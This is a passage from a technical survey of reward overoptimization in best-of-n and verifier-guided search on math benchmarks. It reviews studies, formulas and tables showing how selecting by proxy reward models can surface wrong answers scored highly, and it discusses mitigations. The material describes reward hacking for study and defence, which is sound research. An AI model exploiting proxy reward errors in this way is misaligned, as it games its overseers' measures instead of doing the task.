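The final odds of a correct answer are the generator's own odds multiplied by the slope. For example, a generator that solves a problem 20 percent of the time has odds of 1 to 4. If a correct solution is ten times as likely as a wrong one to get the verifier's very highest scores, the slope is 10 and the final odds are 10 to 4. Accuracy then levels off at 71 percent, however many samples the developer draws. If the slope is less than 1, accuracy ends up lower than it started.

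Reinforcement learning may run into the same limit. Dorner and colleagues show that if a policy gets a reward of 1 for clearing the verifier's threshold and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy approaches drawing samples from the original policy until one clears the threshold, as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. As the threshold becomes very strict, the accuracy of this procedure approaches the same limit as that of best-of-n. This result describes the optimum, however, and a training run may stop well short of it or be unstable.

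To check the theory, the team drew 1,000 responses to each of a few questions and had Qwen3 and Llama models grade them from 0 to 10. The predicted curves closely matched the simulated ones. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the team used the same responses both to estimate the ROC curve and to simulate best-of-n. The formula is also a mathematical identity, so it must hold if the ROC curve is correct. The verifiers were general models prompted to grade, not models trained on answer labels as the GSM8K verifiers were, but the proof doesn't depend on how a verifier was made.

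### A verifier that held up to 1,860 samples

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) give the best evidence that a decline is avoidable. They fine-tuned both the generator and the verifiers from the GPT-4 base model, sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and graded the selected solution by its final answer. At 1,860 samples, the KL distance is 6.5 nats, one and a half nats beyond the GSM8K peak.

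"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared two verifiers. The outcome model was trained, like the GSM8K verifier, on whether solutions reached the correct answer, with 100 samples per problem. The process reward model was trained on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps, and it scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. The process model reached 78.2 percent when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat the outcome model at every number of solutions tested, and its lead widened as the number grew. The outcome model did slightly better than a majority vote over all the samples.

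Lightman and colleagues report no overall decline for either model, but on the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome model's accuracy fell slightly as n increased. They interpret this as a sign that the search had found wrong solutions that the model scored highly. The process model stayed robust on the same samples.

One would expect to see this first on easy problems. The generator already gets most of them right, so search can add little, but a wrong solution with a top score can still lower accuracy a lot. On hard problems, the gain from finding any correct solution can hide the same flaw over a wide range of n. Li, Cao and colleagues likewise found in *Fixing the Broken Compass* that choosing by reward model can hurt performance on easy questions.

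So the outcome model, which is more similar to the 2022 proxies, is only partly a counterexample. The process model is a better one, but its training relied on human labels for the steps as well as the answer key, and the researchers chose which solutions people saw. For most of the data collection, they showed labelers solutions that the current process model rated highly but that the answer check had marked wrong. They did this in ten rounds, retraining the model between rounds. In that phase, only about 13 percent of the labeled solutions were correct to the end.

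Of the three types of solution, this procedure searches for the 1 percent with a score of 2 and adds them to the training data with the right label. It also resembles the repeated updates that protected the Atari agents from persistent exploitation. This procedure may explain the robustness better than the step labels do, but the large-scale comparison cannot separate the two explanations because the verifiers differed in both their data and their labels. The process model also made errors. In one published example, it accepted a solution that counted five ways for two players to exchange balls of the same color when there were ten.

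To separate these factors, Lightman and colleagues ran smaller experiments with models pretrained on roughly 200 times less compute. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used the large process model to label the data, an approach they compare to the learned gold model of 2022. Unlike that gold model, the process model supplied training labels, while the answer check still graded the outcome.

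Lightman and colleagues trained three series of small verifiers on identical solutions. The first learned from a large model's labels for each step, the second from that model's verdict on the whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of training data when the verifiers chose among 500 solutions per problem. The large model's verdicts also produced a noticeably better verifier than the answer check did, even though the answer check was used to grade the results. The researchers attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the answer check labels as correct.

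Choosing convincing wrong answers for 80 percent of the training data made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient. But when the researchers also retrained the selecting model along the way, training became unstable and the resulting verifiers were no better. These experiments therefore support choosing hard examples more than they support repeatedly retraining the model that selects them. The researchers did not measure whether either method prevents a decline at high n.

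The large-scale curves also would not show a decline as small as the one the 2022 formula implies just after a peak. For n up to 1,000, the researchers could draw many subsets of the 1,860 samples and see how much the result varied, but at n = 1,860 there is only one set. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 78 percent, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points.

### Search guided by a verifier

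Best-of-n uses the verifier only once, after the solutions are written. A verifier can also guide a solution while the model is writing it, and *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested this approach. Its result can sometimes be mistaken for a fall in accuracy if the reader overlooks what was compared.

They used beam search. At each step of a solution, the generator proposes K continuations, the verifier scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search keeps the best b. The generator then proposes K/b continuations for each of these, and this repeats until there are b complete solutions. They compared this with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes b complete solutions independently, without a verifier. For both methods, they measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions is correct.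 They did not measure the accuracy of a single chosen answer.

Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B generated the solutions. One type of verifier was trained on 50 sampled solutions per GSM8K problem and 100 per MATH problem to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer would be correct. The other type was a process reward model trained on a public set of step labels, some of which were noisy or missing.

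With b = 1 on GSM8K, search with the process model solved over 20 percentage points more problems than a single sample did. This advantage shrank as b increased and became a deficit by b = 16. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the answer-trained verifier at b = 4 and led by about 20 points at b = 32. For DeepSeekMath, the deficit at b = 32 rose from 3.1 points on the easiest MATH problems to 23.9 on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the deficit on that level was 32.8 points.

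The coverage of guided search was still rising, only more slowly than that of repeated sampling, so none of this is overoptimization in the strict sense. The two methods also used unequal compute, because with K/b fixed at 8, search generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it finished. Repeated sampling also has the advantage that its coverage can't fall, since another attempt never removes a correct solution from the pool, but finding that solution still requires a perfect checker.

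Another of their experiments comes closer to overoptimization. Yu and colleagues kept b at 8 and increased K, so the verifier chose the same number of partial solutions from a larger pool. Coverage did not improve, and in some settings it fell. They saw a similar pattern at the first selection step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the pool grew, it contained a viable partial solution for more problems, but the verifier's success at keeping one rose only marginally, leveled off or fell.

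Selection errors were also the main reason for failure overall. In 77 to 89 percent of the problems that search with the answer-trained verifier failed to solve, the verifier discarded all the viable partial solutions at some step. The researchers counted a partial solution as viable if any of several attempts to complete it reached the right answer. This method can miss a viable partial solution that rarely succeeds, and it can count a partial solution as viable because of one lucky completion.

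As with voting on GSM8K, trusting the ranking less helped. The researchers chose at random which paths to keep, favoring high scores, instead of always keeping the top ones. The share of selection steps that kept a viable path rose by about 2 points on GSM8K and by as much as 11.8 points on levels of MATH left out of the training data. The researchers did not vary the verifier's size or the amount of training data, and they say that increasing either might reduce the failures.

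### Extrapolating from small n

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a pass-or-fail gold reward, a prediction like the one made in 2022, from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000, is impossible in general. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100 percent, and any measured range of sample counts, there are two other verifiers whose curves match it as closely as one likes over that range. As the number of samples grows further, the accuracy of one approaches zero and that of the other approaches 100 percent. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, accuracy cannot fall, but its further rise still cannot be predicted.

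The top and bottom rows of the table show how this can happen. At three samples, the two verifiers score 0.85 and 0.88, a difference too small to detect reliably on a few hundred test problems. At 256 samples, one is almost always wrong and the other is almost always right. The two differ only in whether the top 1 percent of samples are correct, and a small search rarely includes any of those samples.

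Real verifiers behave similarly, though less dramatically. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. Over the full GSM8K test set, a Qwen3 verifier with 4 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion when n was small, but a clear gap opened as n grew. A developer who compared the two with only a few samples would have concluded that verifier size doesn't matter.

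*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) bounds how much false positives can lower the success rate when a verifier accepts or rejects each of n sampled solutions and one accepted solution is picked at random. Compared with a verifier that misses as many correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, the loss is at most n times the false-positive rate. If the verifier accepts one in 1,000 wrong solutions, the loss at n = 10 is at most one percentage point, too little to notice in most experiments. At n = 1,000 the bound reaches 100 percentage points and rules nothing out, and the success rate approaches a ceiling set by the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

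The impossibility proof is compatible with the successful prediction of 2022. The proof concerns what could happen with some verifier, and the verifiers it constructs may be unlike any that training produces. The 2022 result showed that one family of proxies behaved regularly between 6 and 10 nats, under a learned gold model with a continuous score. Finding out whether math verifiers are as regular would require measuring curves that run well past the peak.

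The experiments on math verifiers leave that question open. Cobbe and colleagues published their curve before the 2022 formula. Neither Lightman and colleagues nor Dorner and colleagues fitted the formula to their accuracies. Yu and colleagues measured coverage instead of accuracy.

The example with three types of solution shows how quickly the quadratic formula can fail when applied to accuracy. Suppose tiny score differences break all ties, so the usual formula for the KL distance holds. A quadratic in √KL that starts at 0.50 and has the correct peak at n = 6 gives an accuracy of 0.64 at n = 64, where the true value is 0.53. At n = 256 it gives 0.33 instead of 0.08, and from around n = 950 it gives a negative accuracy. The true curve falls faster than the quadratic at first, then flattens as it approaches zero.

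Accuracy averaged over many problems may look more like the 2022 curves than accuracy on any single problem does. For example, three problems might differ only in how common the wrong solutions that the verifier scores highest are, with these making up 1 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent of samples and correct solutions always making up 50 percent. At n = 256, accuracy on the first problem is down to 0.08, but the average over the three is still 0.61. With thousands of problems, each with accuracy collapsing at a different n, the average could decline gently over many nats, and a quadratic might describe it well for a while. The fit would be of little use for predicting how far accuracy will eventually fall, because that depends on which solutions the verifier ranks highest on each problem, and where accuracy has not yet collapsed, those solutions have mostly not appeared in the samples.

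## Preference reward models choosing among math answers

Several recent best-of-n experiments replace the verifier with a general reward model trained on human or AI preferences between chat responses. The reward model chooses among solutions to math problems, and an answer key still supplies the gold reward.

### Two sources of error

For a given response, let s be the reward model's score, h the score that a perfect predictor of the judges' preferences would give, and g the gold reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a common scale,

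s − g = (s − h) + (h − g).

The second bracket was zero in the 2022 experiment, where the gold model labeled the proxy's training data. It is usually nonzero for a preference model, and better training on preferences reduces only the first bracket.

Suppose judges prefer long solutions with many worked steps, but the longest solutions are usually wrong because the policy's reasoning went off course. A reward model that predicted these preferences perfectly would have no error in the 2022 paper's sense. It would still favor the longest solutions, so accuracy would fall once n was large enough for the samples to include them.

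A decline in this setting therefore confirms that the gold reward can rise and then fall even when it doesn't come from a learned model, but it is weak evidence about the other regularities. If a second reward model does better, it may be larger, or the judges who labeled its training data may have cared more about correct answers. A curve that keeps rising is more informative, because it shows that optimizing the proxy kept increasing the gold reward even though the proxy was trained on preferences rather than correctness.

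### Four reward models and up to 8,192 samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ran the widest of these tests. They used the GSM8K test set, 512 problems from MATH, and about 200 college-level multiple-choice questions in math and chemistry from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. They drew about 20,000 responses to each question and simulated best-of-n on 50 random subsets for each n, up to n = 8,192, which corresponds to a KL distance of 8.0 nats.

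The experiments used four existing reward models. OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, comes from OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chat assistant. The others were Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ArmoRM (8 billion).

With OASST on GSM8K, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the OASST score kept rising. The paper plots the peaks without printing their values, but it includes a table of the difference in accuracy between n = 8,192 and a single response. For GSM8K, this difference is a percentage of the single-response accuracy, with standard errors.

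| Policy | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 ± 1.9 | +11.5 ± 1.8 | +27.4 ± 1.5 | +30.5 ± 1.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +13.1 ± 1.0 |
| Phi-3-Small (7B) | −3.1 ± 1.2 | +1.2 ± 1.1 | +5.7 ± 1.0 | +5.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 ± 2.0 | +22.5 ± 2.1 | +58.3 ± 1.9 | +63.7 ± 1.8 |

With OASST, all four policies ended below their starting point, so a developer who generated 8,192 samples would have done better to pick one at random. With the other reward models, every policy ended above its starting point. Some of those curves may have peaked earlier and lost part of their gain, which we can't tell from the endpoints alone, but Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n kept improving in some combinations of task, policy and reward model.

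They also plotted the scores of all the responses to one GSM8K problem. ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct response, so best-of-n would always succeed on that problem with enough samples. This ranking corresponds to the left end of the ROC curve, where only the highest-scoring responses are accepted.

The smallest reward model did worst, as the 2022 results on proxy size suggest. But the four models also differ in training data, and on MATH the 3-billion-parameter Llama-RM beat the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM with each of the three policies tested. For Phi-3-Mini, the gains were 42 percent with Llama-RM and 22 percent with ArmoRM. The MMLU results have standard errors of about 5 to 11 points, which are too large to show whether there was a decline.

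### Policies of different sizes, and of the same size

The table allows a partial check of the 2022 finding that policy size barely matters, because every policy has the same KL distance at a given n.

Phi-3-Mini and Phi-3-Small are the only pair from one family. With OASST on GSM8K, Phi-3-Small, the larger model, lost 3.1 percent and Phi-3-Mini lost 5.6 percent. On MATH, Phi-3-Small lost 4.9 percent, while Phi-3-Mini gained 3.3 percent. If the estimates are treated as independent, the difference between the models on each benchmark is about one and a half standard errors. The pair therefore gives no clear evidence that size matters, but the estimates are too noisy to rule out a moderate effect.

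With the three better reward models, Phi-3-Small gained less than half as much as Phi-3-Mini on both GSM8K and MATH. The larger policy tested in 2022 also started higher and gained less. For the Phi-3 models, the ceiling on accuracy may account for much of the difference, since a policy that already solves 90 percent of problems can improve by at most 11 percent of its starting accuracy.

Policies of equal size differ more sharply. With OASST on GSM8K, Mistral-7B lost 12.1 percent and Phi-3-Small lost 3.1 percent, a difference of almost four standard errors. Part of this difference comes from measuring losses relative to starting accuracy. Mistral gained 64 percent with ArmoRM, so it cannot have started above 61 percent accuracy, and its loss with OASST was at most 7.4 percentage points. Still, a policy's training seems to matter at least as much as its size, and comparing two sizes from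 different families would mix the effects of both.

This evidence is compatible with the 2022 finding but doesn't extend it far. The policies span 3 to 7 billion parameters, a narrower range than in 2022, and the printed results are endpoints. The 2022 claim was about where the peak lies, so testing it would require peak locations for several sizes of one model family.

### Coverage and the reward model's average error

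Huang and colleagues also proved how much a reward model's errors can cost. Two quantities determine the answer for a given question.

One is the reward model's error ε, where ε² is the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over responses that the policy ordinarily gives. The other is coverage, which measures how readily the policy produces the responses one would like to have. If π is the policy and π\* an ideal policy to compare it with, the coverage coefficient is

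C = the average of π\*(y)/π(y) over responses y drawn from π\*.

A small C means good coverage. For a pass-or-fail reward, the natural ideal is the policy restricted to its correct responses. This restriction makes every correct response more likely by the same factor, 1 divided by the policy's accuracy, and C equals that factor. A policy that solves a problem 20 percent of the time has C = 5.

Their main theorem on best-of-n says that its shortfall in true reward, compared with the ideal policy, is at most on the order of

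C/N + √(N·ε²),

leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the reward. The first term falls as N grows, because a good response is more likely to be among the samples. The second term rises, because a larger search finds more of the reward model's mistakes.

The second term arises because best-of-n can make any response at most N times as likely as it was under the policy. The average squared error over selected responses is therefore at most N·ε², and the average error is at most √N·ε. With ε = 0.1, this limit reaches 1 at N = 100. That is the full range of a pass-or-fail reward, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

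This describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues construct examples in which best-of-n loses about √N·ε, but a real reward model may have most of its errors in the middle of its ranking, where a large search does no harm. The average error can also be small when the top of the ranking is bad, as in the earlier example with three types of solution, where ε² is only 0.04 but accuracy collapses. The value of ε also doesn't distinguish a badly fitted preference model from a well-fitted one whose judges did not care about correctness.

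The bound depends on the policy through C, which depends on how often the policy succeeds, and through ε, which is an average over the policy's own responses. The policy's size does not appear in the bound, so a larger policy could peak at a lower N than a smaller one, a higher N, or the same N.

### How a pessimistic rule avoids the decline

In best-of-n, N sets both how many candidates there are to choose from and how hard the choice leans on the reward model. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, *InferenceTimePessimism*, that separates these. It gives each response the weight

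w = max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where the developer picks β, and the algorithm sets the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1 over the N samples. It then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The first accepted response is the output. If it accepts none, the version in the experiments falls back on best-of-n.

A response can thus become more likely by a factor of roughly the reward's range divided by β, and no more, however many samples the developer draws. Under best-of-n the corresponding factor is N, which has no limit. The shortfall of the pessimistic rule is at most on the order of

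√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

once N is large enough, and N does not appear in the bound. With the best β, all three terms are about √(C·ε²). The team also proves that no algorithm working from the same samples and scores can guarantee a substantially smaller shortfall, whereas best-of-n can miss this mark even with the best N.

For the three types of solution, accuracy depends heavily on β. With β = 0.265, the cutoff is 0.5 and accuracy stays at 94 percent for any large N. With β at 0.01 or below, the cutoff rises to 1 or higher, and the rule returns only the wrong solutions that score 2. The guarantee still holds there, but ε²/β is at least 4, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

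With the OASST reward model, the pessimistic rule turned the losses on GSM8K into small gains, from 0.3 percent for Phi-3-Small to 5.2 percent for Llama-3-3B. But with a good reward model, it gained less than best-of-n, 53 percent compared with 64 for ArmoRM and Mistral-7B. These figures use the best-performing β, which a developer would need some graded questions to find.

Graded questions can also be used to choose N, and best-of-n with a well-chosen N did about as well. Huang and colleagues expected this for pass-or-fail rewards, because best-of-n is nearly optimal when the ideal policy boosts all correct responses equally. The general theorem also allows for an ideal policy that boosts some responses far more than others.

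### A decline partly about format

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 solutions per GSM8K problem from one policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They tried three reward models: OASST and two Skywork models from 2025 with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. (Their settings list an OASST version built on the language model DeBERTa, while Huang and colleagues used one built on Pythia, so the shared name covers two proxies.)

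Accuracy rose and then fell with all three reward models. With OASST, it peaked at 79.3 percent and had fallen to 71.5 percent at n = 512, a KL distance of 5.2 nats. The GSM8K verifier of Cobbe and colleagues was only just past its peak at that distance. The paper plots the two Skywork curves without giving their values, but reports that OASST performed better than both.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from formatting errors rather than worse mathematics. The prompt asks for the final number after a row of four hash signs. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but some don't follow the format, and that filtering out the misformatted ones helps. The checker thus seems to mark some correct answers wrong. A reward model trained on chat preferences probably hasn't learned to favor the hash signs, so a search for the responses it scores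 highest could select more solutions that omit them.

The same policy's results on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fit this explanation. Accuracy with OASST fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent at n = 512. Many of those tasks offer only a few possible answers, so guessing should score well above 1.7 percent if the checker can parse the answers.

Formatting doesn't explain every failure, however. One GSM8K problem says that Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah and asks how his amount compares with David's. The response that OASST ranked first among 1,000 took half of David's amount instead and arrived at 50 pounds, when the right answer is 100. The response was long, carefully numbered and missing the hash signs, but it would be wrong even if the grader ignored formatting.

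To counter the decline, the team penalized unusual responses. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on the policy's ordinary solutions to GSM8K training problems, then used the network's error on each new response to measure how unusual it was. Selecting by OASST score minus a multiple of this error raised the peak to 82.6 percent, and the result at n = 512 was 81.1 percent. The paper describes the improvement with n as monotonic, but its table shows this 1.5-point fall from the peak.

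Selecting by familiarity alone, with no reward score, peaked at 81.3 percent and still reached 80.3 percent at n = 512. It beat the reward model even at the reward model's best n. This result supports the extremal explanation of 2022, that the damage comes from responses unlike those the proxy learned from. The same result would also occur if ordinary solutions usually have the hash signs and the penalty mostly restores them. Grading the same selected responses with a checker that ignores format would separate the two explanations.

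### When a turning point must exist

Neither experiment shows whether a decline was inevitable, a question Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out to answer in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL distance keep growing. Their abstract calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods including best-of-n, but their theorem shows only that the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as n grows. It can therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline steadily, and a hacking threshold exists only when it rises and then falls.

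Even this is too strong as stated, because the theorem covers any bounded true reward. If one sample in a million in the earlier example with three types of solution gets a score of 3 and is correct, accuracy changes direction twice. It rises to 0.93 at n = 6, drops to about 0.001 at n = 1,000, and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 1,000,000.

A result in Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), *Whether or Where?*, supplies the missing condition. Let Q(u) be the share of correct responses at percentile u of the proxy's ranking. The accuracy of best-of-n is

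V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du,

which averages Q with more and more weight on the top percentiles. Gui and colleagues prove that V cannot turn more often than Q does. If Q never falls, neither does V, and if Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V has at most one peak. In the example with a score of 3, Q goes up, down and up again, which permits the second turn.

A threshold must exist if choosing among some number of samples gives higher accuracy than taking a single response, and the responses at the very top of the ranking are correct no more often than average. As the number of samples, n, grows, accuracy approaches that of the top responses, so any earlier gain must disappear.

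*Whether or Where?* also works out which kinds of error produce such a peak. Under the 2022 regressional account, the score equals the true reward plus independent noise.

- With normally distributed noise, best-of-n keeps improving. A very large error is so much rarer than a slightly smaller one that an extreme score is still good evidence of a good response.
- With Laplace noise, whose tails shrink more slowly, the gain levels off.
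- With heavy-tailed noise, such as a Student t distribution, the true reward eventually returns to the average of a random response. Freak errors are then common enough to account for nearly all extreme scores, whether the response is good or bad.

Independent noise with heavier tails can produce a rise and fall on its own, so the 2022 curves may not need the extremal explanation. Even normal noise can do this if bad responses have noisier scores than good ones, and best-of-n can then end up worse than random selection. In one simulation with such a decline, the proxy still ranked pairs of responses correctly 83 percent of the time.

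### Predicting the onset from the top of the ranking

If Q determines the whole curve, a developer might be able to predict the decline by estimating the upper end of Q. At n = 64, almost half of the weight in the integral lies above the 99th percentile, so averages over all responses are of little use for this estimate. Gui and colleagues propose a statistic called tail excess, which is the accuracy among the top-ranked responses minus the average accuracy. A negative value means that a top-ranked response is less likely to be correct than a randomly chosen one.

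The scores alone aren't enough to calculate this number. Someone has to grade the top-ranked responses, which is easy with an answer key and difficult without one. *HedgeTune*, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the threshold, also takes true rewards as an input. Gui and colleagues mention another team's method, *Best-of-Tails*, which needs no grades because it uses only the shape of the score distribution. But two reward models can have identical score distributions and differ completely in which of their top responses are correct.

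In their math experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given the question, no curve had a statistically supported decline up to n = 256, or 4.5 nats. This shows that a preference model can choose among math answers over a fair range of n without making the chosen answers worse. It doesn't contradict the declines with OASST, since the policy, the proxies and the range of n all differ.

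A decline appeared on MATH-500 when one of the four, a Tulu reward model, was given the answer without the question. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at n = 256 (95 percent interval 3.2 to 8.8). The tail excess for the top 1 percent also changed sign, from +0.054 with the question to −0.031 without it. But when the researchers masked the question instead of removing it, the decline shrank to 0.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The unusual input layout seems to have lowered accuracy more than the missing information did.

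The team ran a larger test on public data with 32 responses per prompt from four policies, covering five tasks and 65 combinations of task and learned reward model. They estimated the tail excess of the top four responses on one half of each dataset. Where it was negative, they used that half to choose a maximum n and measured the benefit on the other half. The tail excess reliably indicated where capping n would help, but plain ranking accuracy did so about equally well.

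That predicts whether limiting n helps within the observed range. It cannot be extended to larger n, for the same reason that verifier curves could not be extrapolated from small n. In simulations with a t distribution of 30 degrees of freedom, accuracy was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the average. Within the 32 responses of the public data, such failures were rare, and all occurred in code generation.

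## Learned gold scores and exact answers compared on the same math tasks

Experiments with learned gold models usually also differ from experiments with answer keys in their policies, proxies and tasks, so a difference between their curves could have many causes. A team at Yonsei University removed most of these differences by applying both kinds of gold reward to the same math responses. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for proxies the team trained on varying amounts of data and for some existing reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to fourteen existing reward models and gives results for each.

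### Fourteen reward models, each scored twice

In the 2025 experiment, a policy generated 1,024 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. At n = 1,024, the KL distance is 5.9 nats. The team scored each selected solution with a learned gold model, the 7-billion-parameter process reward model Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, and by exact-answer match, which the paper calls the oracle reward. They ran the experiment with two policies, the math-specialized MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

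Nine of the reward models score a solution as a whole, and five, including the gold model, score each step. The team combined the step scores using a geometric mean, so that a solution didn't lose points merely for having more steps. None of the proxies was trained on the gold model's labels, so the experiment tests ready-made reward models rather than repeating the 2022 design.

The team chose the Skywork model as the learned gold because, when checked against an answer key, it picked correct answers most often in best-of-64. Researchers who study essays or advice have no answer key for checking their gold model, so any agreement found here between learned gold scores and exact answers is probably better than they could expect.

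### How the paper defines the degree of overoptimization

To reduce each pair of curves to one number, Kim and colleagues fit the 2022 best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), to the gold reward and to the proxy reward. If f is the fitted gold curve and g the fitted proxy curve, the degree of overoptimization is

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx,

the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve. The upper limit k is the largest distance measured. (The paper calls k a KL distance, but the curves are functions of its square root, which makes k about 2.44.) A γ of 0 means that the two curves coincide. Using the learned gold for f gives γ_gold, and using accuracy gives γ_oracle.

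Despite its name, γ doesn't measure overoptimization in the strict sense, where the gold reward falls as the proxy reward rises. Suppose the proxy reward rises in a straight line, g(x) = x. Then γ is 1 if the gold reward also rises in a straight line but half as fast, so that it never falls. γ is also 1 if the gold reward follows x(1 − 0.308x), which peaks at about n = 37 and has lost a quarter of its peak gain by n = 1,024. The value of γ also depends on how one puts a reward model's raw scores and an accuracy on a common scale, and the paper gives no rule for doing so.

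Kim and colleagues fitted the 2022 formula to exact-answer accuracy, so their results bear on the 2022 claim about the curve's form. They describe the match with their data as strong. Because they report no measure of the error and fitted the curves to the whole measured range, this is weaker support than the 2022 prediction of results at n = 60,000.

### Two scores that rank proxies almost alike

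The table gives the results for the MetaMATH policy, with accuracies in percent and model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Reward model | Scores | γ_gold | γ_oracle | Best-of-64 accuracy, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 PRM, 7B (the gold model) | steps | 0 | 0.416 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | steps | 0.307 | 0.457 | 52.8 |
| InternLM2, 7B | whole | 0.510 | 0.598 | 46.0 |
| InternLM2, 20B | whole | 0.548 | 0.661 | 41.6 |
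| GRM-Llama3, 8B | whole | 0.667 | 0.736 | 39.6 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | whole | 0.663 | 0.752 | 39.4 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | steps | 0.634 | 0.757 | 37.4 |
| ReasonEval, 7B | steps | 0.668 | 0.772 | 37.0 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | whole | 0.720 | 0.782 | 37.8 |
| Eurus, 7B | whole | 0.777 | 0.801 | 35.6 |
| Llemma PRM, 7B | steps | 0.815 | 0.888 | 32.2 |
| GRM-Gemma, 2B | whole | 0.886 | 0.924 | 29.6 |
| Beaver, 7B | whole | 0.971 | 0.970 | 29.6 |
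| OASST, 1.4B | whole | 0.994 | 0.994 | 26.2 |

The two versions of γ rank the thirteen proxies other than the gold model in nearly the same order. Only GRM-Llama3 and Math-Shepherd trade places, and the rank correlation is 0.98. Some of this agreement arises because both versions use the same proxy curve g. But best-of-64 accuracy doesn't use that curve, and its rank correlation with γ_gold is still 0.95. Someone with this particular gold model but no answer key would have ranked the proxies almost correctly.

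The Llama-3-8B-Instruct results shouldn't count as a second confirmation. For twelve of the thirteen proxies, γ_oracle is 1.76 times γ_gold, within rounding. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to give the same ratio for twelve reward models, so at most one of the two columns contains independent information.

It is still unclear whether the learned score and the accuracy peak at the same n. The 2025 paper plots both against KL distance for each reward model but doesn't state where they peak, and the peak positions can't be recovered from γ. In the 2024 experiments, the fall in gold reward also appeared in accuracy, but this doesn't show that both falls began together.

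A more informative summary would report the curve's maximum and final scores separately, as *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) does for curves of ground-truth scores with up to 32 responses. A final score below the maximum shows a drop, though a small drop may be noise. Many comparisons of reward models still leave out these two scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, reports best-of-n accuracy on MATH500 as a single average over five values of n from 8 to 128.

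### Where the learned score is too generous

Learned gold scores and exact answers disagree most clearly when the Skywork model is both the proxy and the gold model. Its degree of overoptimization, γ, is then 0 by construction. Under exact answers, the same selections have a γ of 0.416, only slightly better than the Qwen model's 0.457. The more closely a proxy resembles the learned gold model, the closer its γ under that gold model gets to zero, whether or not the errors they share are disappearing.

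For eleven of the thirteen proxies, γ_oracle is larger than γ_gold. A general shift could come from the scaling, since a reward score and an accuracy have different units. But the shift is uneven, averaging 0.11 for the four proxies that score steps, as the gold model does, and 0.05 for the nine that score whole solutions. The difference also appears among proxies with almost the same γ_gold. Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval, which score steps, have shifts of 0.12 and 0.10, compared with 0.09 for Skywork-Reward and 0.07 for GRM-Llama3, which score whole solutions. This would be expected if a learned gold model overrates proxies that make mistakes similar to its own, a caveat given in the 2022 paper. Four step-scoring proxies are too few to settle the question, and InternLM2 20B is an exception, with a shift of 0.11 even though it scores whole solutions.

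Reward models could share the mistake of giving high scores to coherent solutions to the wrong problem. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested math reward models with the question hidden. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model choosing among 16 solutions, hiding the question lowered the average benchmark score by only 0.4 points, to 66.1. A reward model that performs almost as well without the question may be judging mainly whether the solution is internally consistent. If the gold model and the proxy both do this, they will both give high scores to a consistent solution based on a misreading of the problem, and only a comparison with the answer key will reveal the error.

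A learned gold is still standard for tasks with no answer key. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) measured best-of-n up to n = 405 using a Mistral-7B reward model in place of human preferences. The Yonsei results suggest that such a setup can rank reward models roughly correctly, but they give less reason to trust the size of the measured gap between proxy and truth.

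### Proxy size and training data

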